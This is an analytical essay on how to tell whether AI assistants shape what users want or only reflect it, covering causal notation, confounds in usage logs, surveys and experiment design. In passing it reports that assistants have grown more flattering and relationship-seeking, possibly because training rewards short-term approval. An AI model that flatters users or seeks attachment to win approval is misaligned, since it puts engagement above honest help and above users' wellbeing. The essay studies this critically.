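# How to tell whether AI assistants shape what users want or only reflect it

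## The question, and what would count as an answer

AI assistants are programs, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that answer questions, draft text and carry out tasks in conversation. They differ in manner as well as ability. For example, one assistant will praise a weak business plan that another will criticise. An assistant's *behaviour* is how it acts towards its users, including how warm, agreeable, blunt or ready to refuse it is. Its *character* is the set of stable dispositions behind that behaviour. Developers set the character by training the underlying model, writing a system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user types anything) and adding filters that block some outputs.

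Developers say they build the assistants that users want, and users often agree. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced it would withdraw GPT-4o, a model from 2024, from ChatGPT. It had already retired the model around the launch of GPT-5, then restored it after some paying subscribers said they preferred its "conversational style and warmth". By January only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, or about 100,000 people according to Fortune (2026). One user wrote on X that every model can say "I love you", but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it".

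People who use a warm assistant may say they want warmth for several reasons. They may always have wanted it, because people who like a friendly manner picked GPT-4o and stayed, while people who found it cloying went elsewhere. This is *selection*. Or months of friendly replies may have led them to want friendliness, and the same people would now ask for something drier if they had spent those months with a drier assistant. This is *shaping*, a change in what a person wants from assistants caused by the assistant behaviour they have experienced. The company may also have moved towards its users. This is a *market response*, in which developers change an assistant's behaviour because of what people choose, rate or pay for.

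OpenAI's announcement is direct evidence that the company responded to its users. The company wrote that feedback about GPT-4o "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that it had added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. But the announcement doesn't explain where users' taste for warmth came from, and everything in it is consistent with both selection and shaping.

These processes can all run at once and reinforce each other. Media researchers call this loop a *reinforcing spiral*. People choose what to read or watch partly based on their existing interests, what they find changes those interests, and the changed interests guide the next choice. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) apply this idea to assistants in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*. They conclude that when someone keeps choosing the same thing, the choice may come from an existing preference, from earlier exposure,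 or from both. They also note that these loops don't always escalate, because the rest of a person's life can weaken them. So a study has to find out how much each process contributes, and for whom.

### Why the answer matters

The question matters to anyone who hopes to influence how assistants behave. MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, argue that the choice of character is among the most important decisions in AI, since assistants will advise on a large share of the world's decisions. The main objection they raise to their own view is that the effects of today's choices will not last. Competition for profit, user satisfaction and public approval may force every company into the same narrow range of characters, or lead companies to let each user customise the character. In both cases the developer's own ideas about good character would have little influence.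 Users can also instruct an assistant to act differently, or get round its character by rewriting the system prompt or retraining the model.

Users can already customise AI assistants to a modest degree. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 22 January 2026 describe a more conversational default personality for GPT-5.2 Instant and a settings menu where users can pick another style or adjust warmth and emoji use.

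MacAskill and Davidson grant that these pressures are strong, but offer several replies. One is that the constraints are loose. Companies with different cultures survive side by side, and people who ask an assistant how to vote often have only weak views on what a good answer would look like, so they would accept many. Another reply, which bears directly on shaping, is that the public has no firm expectations yet about how AI should behave and will form them from the assistants it encounters. They describe two situations that could each be stable. People might come to expect assistants to have ethical commitments, and be horrified when one helps with something unethical. Or people might come to see assistants as pure instruments, so that help with anything legal would feel natural and companies would build assistants to meet that expectation.

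This reply is a hypothesis. MacAskill and Davidson support it with past swings in public opinion on nuclear power, the pesticide DDT and facial recognition, but present no measurements of people who use assistants. The hypothesis holds only if exposure to an assistant changes what people expect or want, and the change lasts and is large enough to alter what companies find worth building.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong took the opposite view. In the discussion under *AI Character is a big deal*, the version of the essay posted there, the commenter wrote that what AI companies aim for is "almost 100% downstream of competitive considerations". The commenter's example was corrigibility, a system's readiness to accept correction and control. Someone worried about safety might want a highly corrigible assistant, but such an assistant would also help users commit crimes, which would embarrass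 the company and expose it to liability. The commenter argued that companies therefore build assistants with opinions about what is acceptable.

A sceptic can also argue that people come to assistants with tastes formed over a lifetime of dealing with other people, and that a few months with a chatbot may barely change them. The sceptic can add that if users only put up with a popular assistant's manner, a rival could profit by offering one they like, and that users who can change the tone in a settings menu don't have to keep the default.

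Both sides accept that companies follow demand to a large extent. What divides them is whether demand stays still. If people want the same things whatever they have used, competition will sooner or later find out what those things are, and early choices about character will fade. If wants move with use, competition will still find them, but what it finds will depend partly on what companies released earlier. That difference can be put to a test. Take two groups of similar people and give them assistants with different characters for some months. The sceptic predicts that afterwards they will want much the same thing, and MacAskill and Davidson's argument implies that they won't. (A sceptic could live with a small difference, or one that vanishes in a week, so size and duration matter as much as the bare existence of an effect.)

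### What people mean by "preference"

Anyone measuring a change in what users want must first say which kind of wanting they mean. Studies and company announcements use the word "preference" for at least five different things, and often mix in two kinds of expectation.

| Term | What it refers to | A question that would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Pleasure in an exchange as it happens | How enjoyable was this conversation? |
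| Wanting to continue | The pull to carry on, or to come back | Would you like to talk to this assistant again tomorrow? |
| Choice | The behaviour a person takes when all are equally available | Which of these two should handle your next task? |
| Willingness to pay | What a person would give up to get one behaviour over another | How much extra a month would you pay for this one? |
| Stated ideal | A person's description of the best assistant | What should a good assistant be like? |
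| Predictive expectation | What a person thinks assistants will do | If you show an assistant a bad plan, will it tell you? |
| Normative expectation | What a person thinks assistants ought to do | Should it tell you? |

From here on, "preference" without further qualification means choice under equal availability.

These measures can disagree, even within one person. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) draws on psychological research that separates liking from wanting, and reports that the two diverged among people who used a relationship-seeking AI for a month. The reasons people give are also a weak guide. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), participants often cited quality and personalisation to explain when they wanted AI help with emails, but neither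 factor predicted which emails they preferred help with. They also underestimated how much the effort of writing an email influenced them.

The form of a question can change the answer. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review decades of decision research in which people's expressed preferences differ depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Measuring a preference can also change it. After a choice, people tend to value the option they took more and the one they rejected less, and Kanwal and Tran report that this happens most when the original preference was weak or uncertain. That finding lends some plausibility to MacAskill and Davidson's reply, since they describe the public's expectations of AI as weak and uncertain. It also means that researchers may create part of the preference they set out to record.

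A study of one row of the table may be weak evidence about another. The GPT-4o episode concerned liking and choice, while MacAskill and Davidson's two stable situations mainly concern normative expectations, meaning what people would be shocked to see an assistant do. Someone who has used a flattering assistant for a year might predict flattery from every assistant, enjoy it in the moment, and still think it wrong. A researcher who found only that this person's enjoyment had increased would not have tested the hypothesis about expectations.

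Kanwal and Tran also distinguish layers of preference by how long they last: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and broad values. An assistant that changes the tone a person enjoys this evening has a much smaller effect than one that changes their view of what good advice is.

### Staying with an assistant for other reasons

Suppose someone has used the same warm assistant for a year and doesn't want to leave. Their taste may have changed, but they may also be staying for more ordinary reasons.

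The person may open that app out of habit. They may have learnt how to phrase requests so that this assistant does good work, and would get worse results from another until they learnt how to use it. It may also be hard to leave, because their old conversations are there, the assistant's memory holds details about their life and work, and perhaps an employer pays for it. And they may have learnt something about the product. Someone who thought a friendly assistant would be useless for serious work, and then found that it wasn't, has better information but may want exactly what they wanted before.

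New information is the hardest of these to separate from taste. Kanwal and Tran describe research in which people keep the same goal but change how they pursue it. A writer who moves from a warm assistant to a blunt one after seeing that the blunt one catches more mistakes has done the same, since the goal is still a better text. If two people have the same facts, the same skill and no obstacle to switching, but still choose differently because of what they have used, that is a change of taste.

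The distinction hardly matters for next quarter's sales, since a customer who stays out of habit pays as much as one who stays because they prefer the product. It matters a good deal for the dispute about character. A rival can offer a free trial to people who don't know its product, and can make switching easier with a tool that imports old conversations. If ignorance and inconvenience were the only things keeping people with an assistant, the sceptic would be largely right, and early choices about character would stop influencing users as soon as a rival had a reason to offer an alternative. If the assistant had changed users' tastes, however, they would still prefer it after trying the rival.

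### The effect to estimate

Saying that exposure caused a preference means comparing what happened with a *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened to the same person if they had encountered something else. *Exposure* here means contact with a particular assistant behaviour, for a stated time and in stated kinds of task. Five minutes with a warm assistant and six months with one are different exposures, and a result about one can't be assumed to hold for the other.

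Statisticians express the comparison in the notation of potential outcomes. Fix a menu of two assistants, one warm and one plain, equally capable and equally cheap. Let A be a month with a warm assistant and B a month with a plain one. Write Yᵢ(A) for what person *i* picks from the menu after A, with 1 for the warm option and 0 for the plain one, and Yᵢ(B) for what the same person would pick after B. The effect on that person is

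Yᵢ(A) − Yᵢ(B).

A value of 1 means the person picks warmth after the warm month and would have picked plainness after the plain one. A value of 0 means the month made no difference to the choice. A value of −1 means the person picks plainness after the warm month and would have picked warmth after the plain one.

Nobody can observe this quantity, because a person who spent March with the warm assistant did not also spend that March with the plain one. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) calls this the fundamental challenge of causal inference, and applies the same notation to the ratings that developers use to train models. Researchers therefore estimate the average difference across many people, written E[Y(A) − Y(B)], by using one group's outcomes to estimate what would have happened to another.

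The stand-in can mislead when there is a *confound*, something that affects both the behaviour people meet and what they later do, and so produces a pattern that looks like a causal effect. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts who write their own questions and then rate the replies. Experts ask about niche topics, so they get replies full of jargon, and their training also makes them like such replies. Anyone who looked only at the ratings would see that replies with jargon were rated higher, and might wrongly conclude that people in general like jargon. Loneliness could be a similar confound with assistants. A lonely person may be more likely both to seek out a companionable assistant and to ask for warmth, without the assistant having changed anything.

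The notation shows exactly where the trouble enters. Compare people who in fact used the warm assistant with people who in fact used the plain one. The gap between them splits into two parts:

E[Y | A] − E[Y | B] = E[Y(A) − Y(B) | A] + ( E[Y(B) | A] − E[Y(B) | B] )

The left side is what a survey of users would find, with "| A" meaning "among people who used A". The first term on the right is shaping, the average effect of the warm assistant on the people who used it. The term in brackets is the difference that would have existed between the groups even if everyone had used the plain assistant. This difference includes selection. It also includes part of any market response, because a company that adapts its assistant to its existing users is matching the assistant's behaviour to tastes they already had.

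Suppose 70% of the warm assistant's users pick warmth from the menu, and 40% of the plain assistant's users do. If 60% of the warm assistant's users would have picked warmth even after using the plain one, then shaping accounts for 10 points of the 30-point gap and prior differences for 20. If only 45% would have, shaping accounts for 25 points and prior differences for 5. The survey results would be the same in both cases, because the survey can't measure what users would have picked after using the other assistant.

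Randomisation avoids this problem. When a coin toss decides who gets which assistant, users' loneliness, expertise or existing fondness for friendly software can't influence the exposure, so the term in brackets is zero apart from chance. *Turtles all the way down*, a paper on causal reasoning in epidemiology, describes the groups in an ideal experiment as exchangeable, so that association equals causation. It says an ideal experiment requires random assignment, blinding, full compliance and no dropouts. If people who dislike a cold assistant quit the study, they would reintroduce selection.

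The notation Yᵢ(A) assumes that the outcome for person *i* depends only on what that person has used, not on which assistants other people use. But people talk about assistants, read about them and pick up norms from each other, and MacAskill and Davidson expect that other people whom AIs have already influenced will partly shape users' views. An experiment that assigns assistants to scattered individuals can detect the direct effect of use but miss a norm that forms only when a whole workplace or country uses the same kind of assistant.

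### The common choice test

A *common choice test* puts this comparison into practice. A researcher offers people with different past exposure the same blind choice between behaviours. Each person might bring a fresh task, see a warm reply and a plain one of equal accuracy and length, both unbranded, and pick the style they want for the rest of the session. Because everyone has the same options, any systematic difference between the groups comes from their past. Saved conversations and subscriptions don't affect the choice, and a task that needs no special phrasing removes most of the advantage of practice.

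But people had tastes before they ever used an assistant, so the meaning of the result depends on how they came to use a particular one. Consider people who picked their own assistants, some of them a warm one. If the differences between users come purely from selection, users of the warm assistant will choose warmth more often than the others, and would have done so by the same margin on the day they signed up. If the differences come purely from shaping, the groups will choose alike on that first day and drift apart later. A researcher who runs the test only once, a year in, will find a gap either way.

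Random assignment helps distinguish shaping from the other explanations. Pure selection predicts no gap between the groups, however long people have used their assistants, because they were assigned by chance. A pure market response also predicts no gap. Pure shaping predicts a gap, even among people who would have picked the other assistant. If both selection and shaping are at work, people who chose their assistant will differ from the start and then grow further apart, while people who were assigned one will differ only by the effect of using it.

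People can tire of an assistant's manner as well as grow attached to it, so shaping need not favour the familiar. If a group used a warm assistant for a month and then preferred plainness more than before, that would be shaping with a negative sign. It would count against the sceptic's assumption that demand stays still, but it would lend little support to MacAskill and Davidson, because demand that moves away from whatever companies have released cannot settle into the self-confirming patterns they describe.

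The closest study to such a test so far compares an AI with a human listener rather than one assistant behaviour with another. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which people recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather talk about it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation, regardless of their preference. When asked afterwards to choose a partner for a future conversation, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The assigned partner made a difference both among people who had first wanted an AI and among those who had first wanted a human, so initial preferences cannot explain the result.

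The sample sizes behind the tests that Shi and colleagues report imply that about 68% of the people who got an AI, and about 62% of those who got a human, had asked for an AI. So the share choosing AI barely changed after a talk with an AI and fell by roughly 17 points after a talk with a human. The study shows that the two exposures led to different choices, which is what Y(A) − Y(B) means. It is much weaker evidence that talking to an AI makes people prefer AI, since most of the change came from people who had talked to a human.

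Their beliefs had also changed. After talking to a human, people rated human partners as far less judgemental than they had before. After talking to an AI, people rated AI as more supportive than they had before, and those who had originally wanted a human now rated it about as highly as those who had wanted an AI did before their conversations. That looks a lot like learning, but the experiments cannot separate learning from a change of taste. People also made the second choice only minutes after the conversation, with the options labelled, and they were only saying what they would choose in future, with no consequences for them. To separate taste from information, a researcher would have to let everyone try both options before the final choice and see whether the gap remained.

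## Why usage figures cannot settle it

Companies already hold week-by-week records of what people ask their assistants, and more than a billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Searching these records costs less than random assignment, but it cannot settle whether an assistant has changed what its users want. People chose their own assistants, and both the assistants and the set of users changed over time. Each of these facts can produce a pattern that looks like shaping, or hide shaping that did take place.

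### Different people in the average

Suppose a developer reports that companionship chats, in which someone talks to the assistant for company, rose from 10% to 15% of all chats in a year. People may be growing closer to their chatbots, but the rise could also come from a change in who the users are. This example uses invented numbers and assumes that every user has the same number of chats.

| Group | Users | Companionship share before | Companionship share after |
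|---|---|---|---|
| Leavers | 20 | 6% | – |
| Stayers | 80 | 11% | 12% |
| Newcomers | 120 | – | 17% |
| Everyone | 100, then 200 | 10% | 15% |

Each total is the weighted average of its groups: (20 × 6 + 80 × 11) / 100 = 10, and (80 × 12 + 120 × 17) / 200 = 15.

When the 20 leavers go, the average rises by one point to 11%, although nobody has changed. The stayers then move from 11% to 12%, which adds another point. The newcomers are already fond of companionship chats when they arrive, and they raise the average from 12% to 15%. So only 1 of the 5 points comes from users changing their behavior. The other 4 are a *composition effect*, a change in an average that occurs because different people are being counted.

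A change in the mix of users can also lower the overall share. If the 120 newcomers had come for help with spreadsheets and spent only 4% of their chats on companionship, the overall share would have fallen to 7.2%, even though the stayers' share still rose by one point.

Between November 2025 and February 2026, personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of use on Claude.ai, and coursework fell from 19% to 12%. In the March edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) attributes some of the fall in coursework to winter holidays and says that a wave of sign-ups brought in more casual users. OpenAI's user base is changing as well. OpenAI reports that, among users who gave their age, people over 35 sent a larger share of ChatGPT messages than a year earlier in almost every country, with a rise of more than 10 percentage points in France and Czechia.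 Any habit more common among people over 35 would have become more common in the French average even if no French user had changed.

Only the stayers' one-point rise could be shaping, and it may have other causes. Some stayers may have lost a partner or moved to a new city. The assistant may have gained a voice mode that made talking for company practical for the first time. The assumption that all users have the same number of chats may also be wrong. If half the stayers spend 2% of their chats on companionship and half spend 20%, the group's share is 11% when everyone chats equally often. If the 20% half then doubles its chats while everyone keeps the same mix, the group's share rises to 14%.

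Usage shares can change a lot depending only on the day of the week. In the June edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) reports that personal use rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and few people would attribute that rise to a change in users' tastes.

A small net change can also hide a large effect. A year with a warm assistant might have raised the stayers' figure by 3 points while boredom with chatbots in general lowered it by 2. Before-and-after figures for a single assistant can't reveal this, because they don't show what the figure would have been if the same 80 people had spent the year with a plainer one.

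### Loyalty without any effect of use

Following the same individuals removes the composition effect, but another mistake is still easy to make. In a hypothetical example, people choose each week between a chatty assistant and a terse one. Half of them like chattiness and pick the chatty assistant with probability 0.8 every week. The other half pick it with probability 0.2. Nobody learns, forms a habit or changes their mind, and each person's choices are independent from week to week.

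A company's records will still show strong loyalty. Of the people who chose the chatty assistant last week, 80% like chattiness, so 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% choose it again. Of those who chose the terse assistant, only 20% like chattiness, so 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% now choose the chatty one. Past use has had no effect on anyone, yet the 36-point gap looks like an effect of a week's exposure.

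The economist James Heckman analysed this problem around 1981 in work on employment. People who were out of work last year are more likely to be out of work this year. Unemployment itself may be a cause, for instance because skills fade or employers avoid applicants with gaps in their record. This is *state dependence*, where being in a state makes a person more likely to be in it later. Or the people who lose their jobs may differ from others in lasting ways, and would have had trouble in both years anyway. Heckman called the resulting pattern *spurious state dependence*.

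Two weeks of records can't tell these apart. Take a second invented population in which everyone is identical, half start with the chatty assistant, and each person then picks it with probability 0.68 if they used it last week and 0.32 if they didn't. Here the whole gap comes from past use, yet the company would see exactly the same 68% and 32%. A third week makes a difference. This is how often people in each population use the chatty assistant in exactly two weeks out of three:

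| Order of choices | Only lasting differences | Only state dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Chatty, chatty, terse | 8% | 10.9% |
| Chatty, terse, chatty | 8% | 5.1% |
| Terse, chatty, chatty | 8% | 10.9% |

If a person's choice last week has no influence on their choice this week, the order of their choices is uninformative and all three sequences are equally common. If it does, the same choice tends to occur several times in a row. So a researcher needs several observations of each person, preferably starting on their first day of use, because records that begin in the second year miss any changes caused by early use.

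Even runs of the same choice don't prove that the assistant shaped what the user wanted. Someone who is lonely for a month can choose the chatty assistant four weeks in a row without the assistant having caused anything. More convincing data come from an outside event, such as an outage or a coin toss, that changed last week's choice and has no other reason to affect this week's. If a researcher makes everyone use the chatty assistant for one week, 50% of the first population will choose it the week after, the same as always, compared with 68% of the second.

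Finding state dependence would still leave the question of taste open, since habit, practice and saved conversations can produce it too.

### Early habits in WildChat

Few outside researchers can see the logs of commercial assistants. One exception is WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT models, which users agreed to share between April 2023 and May 2024. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, used it to study how people settle into a way of addressing a chatbot. They analyzed the opening messages of 139,535 conversations from 7,955 users, using a version of the data that separates the task, such as "a template email for school", from the wording around it, such as "please" or "I need". Software then turned each piece of wording into a vector, a list of numbers, so that the distance between two vectors measures how differently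 two messages are phrased.

People kept bringing new kinds of tasks, about two for every three conversations, but their phrasing settled much sooner. After about five conversations, the average regular user had two to four ways of wording a request and seldom added another. Each user settled into their own style rather than a shared one.

Zhu and colleagues then shuffled the order of each user's conversations, and the settling disappeared. The shuffled data contain the same people at every point, so the settling would have remained if it came from a changing mix of users or fixed differences between them. Something about users' phrasing therefore changes with time, but the shuffle leaves open whether they were getting used to the tool or bringing it a narrower range of work.

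In the paper, users who wrote "please" in one of their first five opening messages used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for other users. Across 13 such words and phrases, the early users' later rate was 5.7 to 49.4 times that of other users. The ratio was only a little above 2 for two arbitrary bits of text, the letter "b" and a comma, so the pattern is specific to meaningful wording.

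Lasting differences between people could produce these ratios alone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a fifth of users are polite people who write "please" in 30% of their messages, and everyone else writes it in 1%, regardless of what they wrote before. About 81% of the users who say "please" in their first five messages will then be polite people. These early users of the word will later use it in 24% of their messages, and the rest will use it in 2.2%. The ratio is 11, close to the 11.5 in the real data, even though early messages in this example have no influence on later ones.

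Zhu and colleagues foresaw this objection and fitted a regression that gives each user a personal baseline tendency to use a word. Early use still multiplied the odds of later use by between 13 and 242, and they conclude that differences between users don't account for the whole effect. But the regression can't establish this, because it assumes that a person's baseline is unrelated to whether they used the word early. In a population like the invented one, the two are closely related, because polite people are the ones who say "please" at the start. Each user also has only one value for early use, so the model can't compare the same person with and without it. The estimated effect of early use would therefore include differences between users that existed before their first message.

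The same difficulty affects their result on how long people keep using the service. Users whose first few messages were more varied stayed longer, by about 5 to 6% more days for each 0.01 increase in the average distance between those messages. Variety may have helped people find good uses for the chatbot, or curious people may both try more phrasings and stay longer.

GPT-4 became available alongside GPT-3.5 in October 2023, which is the closest thing to an experiment in the data. Zhu and colleagues found 246 users who had more than three conversations with each model. These users' last few messages to GPT-3.5 were nearly identical in wording, but their first few to GPT-4 differed from those about as much as a beginner's messages differ from one another. The new model may have restarted exploration, but users chose whether and when to switch, and someone who wants to experiment or has an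 unfamiliar task has reason both to try a new model and to write differently. The comparison also covers a longer time gap between the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 messages than between the neighbouring GPT-3.5 messages, and messages further apart in time would probably differ more anyway. Repeating the comparison around a random date when the user did not switch would show how much of the difference comes from the time gap.

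Even the way users phrase their messages depends on what they use the assistant for. When people sought emotional support, their wording differed from their usual style nearly twice as much as it did in random batches of their own chats. A user who starts bringing personal troubles to an assistant will seem to have become warmer towards it, though they may always have talked about such troubles that way.

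Zhu and colleagues state that their data support no causal conclusion. They also measured how people ask, not what people want in reply. Their finding about how quickly habits settle is useful to anyone planning a study of shaping. If habits settle within about five conversations, a study that recruits people after months of use has missed the period when most of the change happened.

### People who like what they use

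Surveys can reach people who use several assistants, which no single company's logs can do. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American users. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of them and Claude for 7%, but for coding the shares were 39% and 33%. Claude's larger share in coding is poor evidence that it makes people want to program. Respondents who worked in the information sector were about twice as likely as others to use AI for coding (60% against 29%), and they presumably chose that work for other reasons.

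The results on trust are easier to misread. Of the people who used Claude, 76% placed it among their three most trusted platforms, compared with 41% of those who knew of it but didn't use it. For ChatGPT the gap was 24 points. Zou describes this as trust earned through use. But people tend to avoid products they distrust, so users would trust Claude more than non-users do even if using it didn't change their trust, just as the people who chose the chatty assistant last week liked it more than everyone else did. Zou acknowledges near the end of the paper that a one-off survey can't show whether using a product raises trust or trusting people choose to use it.

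Market shares also depend on which population the researcher wants to describe. Zou adjusted the sample to resemble Americans who use AI. Adjusting the same answers to resemble all American adults, which Zou considers a mistake here, cuts ChatGPT's share from 58% to 52% and raises Gemini's from 25% to 31%. Two surveys could therefore show a six-point shift between products even if no one had switched.

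Linking survey answers to usage logs doesn't solve the problem either. Anthropic did this for about 9,700 Claude users in the spring of 2026 and found that those who delegated the most work to Claude were the most optimistic about what AI would do for their jobs. Delegating may have made them optimistic, or people who were already enthusiastic may delegate more. Anthropic adjusted for how long each person had used Claude, as a rough measure of enthusiasm, and the result barely changed, but the company says it can't fully rule out selection.

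### Following users from the day they sign up

Cohort analyses track people by how long they have had an account, and seem to provide information that simpler figures lack. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (June 2026) reported that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day than they did at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The data came from a 0.1% sample of adult users who opened accounts between mid-October 2025 and the start of May 2026.

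The figure for kinds of task counts every kind a person has ever tried, so it can never fall. A user who tried image generation once in November and disliked it still counts as a broader user in May. The figure for number of messages depends heavily on whether the average includes people who stop using the assistant. Suppose four people each begin with 10 messages a day, then two go up to 15 and two stop. Average use has risen by 50% among those still active but fallen by 25% across all four. A cohort analysis therefore needs to include people who stop as zeros in the average, or report how many stopped.

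The effect of time since sign-up is also hard to separate from the effect of calendar date. The data ended in May, so only people who joined by about the end of November 2025 could have reached six months, and OpenAI released new models and features during those same months. A person's time on the service equals the current date minus their sign-up date, so no statistical adjustment can vary one of the three while holding the other two constant. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* attributes rising activity within cohorts both to better models and to people discovering new uses.

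Anthropic's March report compares newer and longer-standing users during a single week in February 2026. People who had joined a year earlier devoted 38% of their conversations to personal matters, and the newest users 44%. People may start with chat about recipes and sport and move on to serious work over time. It is equally possible that the two groups differed from the start, since the early adopters were more technical.

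The report also found that people with at least six months' experience were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude. The gap shrank to about 3 points among people doing the same narrow task, and was about 4 after further adjustments for the model used, the country and the type of use. Anthropic suggests that people learn to get more out of the assistant, but also acknowledges other explanations. Early adopters may be more skilled, and people for whom Claude worked badly have left and don't appear in the data. Comparing people on the same task addresses the possibility that experienced users bring easier requests, but doesn't correct for the absence of people who left.

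In a newer study, Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March 2026 and 624 of them again in September, according to *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (News, 2026). Their average rating of their own capabilities fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale, and the drop was three times as large among 18- to 24-year-olds. New users can't have caused the drop, because the second survey included only people from the first. But more than 70% of the original group did not take part again, and the study had no comparison group without Claude. Anthropic found no evidence that changes in use explained the decline, and said it couldn't tell whether use affects well-being, well-being affects use, or something else affects both. The questions were also about users' lives, so the answers don't directly show what kind of assistant people want.

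### Other causes that imitate shaping

Several other confounds affect usage data, and each tends to leave a trace that researchers can look for. In this table, a *classifier* is a program that sorts chats into categories, and *routing* means sending a message to a different model from the one the user chose or expected.

| Confound | How it can pass for shaping | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
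| Rising capability | The assistant gets better at a task, so people bring it more of that task | The rise begins at a release, among new and old users alike, and only in tasks that the release improved |
| Defaults and silent routing | People keep using whatever the company put in front of them, and the company takes this for a preference | Behaviour shifts overnight for people who never touched the settings, or server records name a different model from the one on screen |
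| Refusals | People take requests that the assistant declines to a rival, and demand seems to have faded | The requests stop soon after a refusal, while the same people use a rival more |
| Developers reacting to demand | The assistant moves towards its users, and the match between them looks like the assistant's influence | Requests and ratings shift before the assistant does |
| Price and bundling | An employer, a school or a discount decides which assistant people use | Use falls when the contract or discount ends, and people use something else at home |
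| Changed classifiers | The company sorts chats in a new way | The series jumps between editions, and relabelling the old chats removes the jump |
| A vocal few | A small group writes most of the reviews and complaints | A random sample of users answers differently |

OpenAI reports that the share of ChatGPT messages involving images and other media has risen to 7.8% since it released a new image model in April 2026. The new model may have driven some of the increase, but it can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI also says the share had been climbing all year.

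When a product has a default, usage figures combine active choice with inaction. Among paying Claude.ai users in February 2026, Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of model at the time, handled 51% of use, although the default was a smaller model, Sonnet. Users had to switch to Opus deliberately, so its share is some evidence of preference. The remaining 49% combines use by people who prefer Sonnet with use by people who never opened the menu.

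A company cannot easily tell from its own usage data how refusals affect what users want. If an assistant starts declining romantic role-play, its logs will soon show less of it, and the developer may decide that users have lost interest. Zou found that about 43% of users already rely on different assistants for different tasks, so many of them could take the request elsewhere. Only data that follow the same person across several services can show whether this happened.

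Bundling matters most for Microsoft's Copilot. In Zou's survey, 20% of Copilot's users had a plan paid for by an employer or school and 8% paid for one themselves, compared with 7% and 25% of ChatGPT's users. Copilot's share was also roughly twice as high for work tasks as for personal ones. If Copilot's users turned out to want a formal, businesslike assistant, their employers' purchasing decisions might explain it.

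Companies often change how they measure usage because their products change. For its June 2026 report, Anthropic replaced seven-day samples with continuous sampling and added a classifier for what each conversation produces. In March, it had explained that its programming tool, Claude Code, splits a job into many small calls to the model, which are labeled as separate tasks. A company could therefore record a greater variety of tasks after redesigning its software, even if the same programmers were doing the same work.

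Complaints and reviews come from people who felt strongly enough to write. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026), an analysis of app-store reviews, found that the odds of a review being negative rather than positive were 1.56 times as high for Claude as for ChatGPT, after adjusting for topic and type of phone. But in Zou's survey, people who ranked both put Claude above ChatGPT for trust by 59 to 41. The two sources measure different things, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Much of what reviewers complained about was also unrelated to how Claude behaves. On the study's index of complaints that bear on trust, Claude scored 14.04 and ChatGPT 2.83, but trouble with accounts and signing in made up 8.28 of Claude's score. The people who protested the withdrawal of GPT-4o may not have represented most users either, since very few ChatGPT users still chose that model when OpenAI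 announced the decision.

### A hundred models, growing warmer

Assistants became friendlier while these figures were being collected. Kirk and colleagues gave the same 100 test prompts to 100 leading models released from 2023 to 2025, and had GPT-4.1 score the replies from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking (behaviour such as joking, claiming feelings or showing a personal interest in the user). Scores rose by 0.95 points a year (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.21). Because one judge applied one scoring guide to every model, a change of classifier can't have produced the rise, although GPT-4.1's standard for friendliness may differ from other judges' standards.

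The trend gives each model that companies released equal weight, whether millions of people use it or almost nobody does, so the assistant a typical user talks to may have become warmer faster or more slowly than the trend suggests. The trend also doesn't show why companies made their models warmer. They may have followed what users asked for. They may also have trained their models on people's approval of brief exchanges, which Kirk and colleagues suspect rewards friendliness that becomes less appealing over a longer period. Shaping could have contributed too, if people who got used to warm assistants then asked for warmer ones.

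Kirk and colleagues also ran a randomised trial alongside this analysis, which is far better evidence about users than the trend. In a survey before the trial, 33% of 2,028 British adults said they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and heavy users of AI were 11 times as likely to have done so. Heavy use might lead people to look for company in a chatbot, or people who want company might become heavy users. Comparing the survey with the trend doesn't show which explanation is right, because anything else that grew between 2023 and 2025 will also appear to rise along with the warmth of the models.

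## How to design a randomised experiment that detects shaping

Companies already run randomised experiments, called *A/B tests*, on their assistants. A company randomly assigns users to one of two versions and compares what the two groups do. Random assignment removes most of the confounds that spoil usage records. But an ordinary A/B test can't detect shaping, because the groups are still using different assistants when the company compares them. The company can't tell whether a difference in behaviour comes from the assistants people used in the past or the ones they are using now.

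### What an A/B test measures

Write Y(history, now) for a user's response, such as whether they come back the next day. The first entry is the assistant the user has had for the past two months, and the second is the one they have today. With W for a warm assistant and P for a plain one, an A/B test that has run for two months compares Y(W, W) with Y(P, P). Averaged over users, the difference has two parts:

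Y(W, W) − Y(P, P) = [ Y(P, W) − Y(P, P) ] + [ Y(W, W) − Y(P, W) ]

The first bracket is present appeal, or how much better people respond to the warm assistant when they have just been using the plain one. The second bracket is the effect of having used the warm assistant for two months, which includes any shaping as well as habit and practice.

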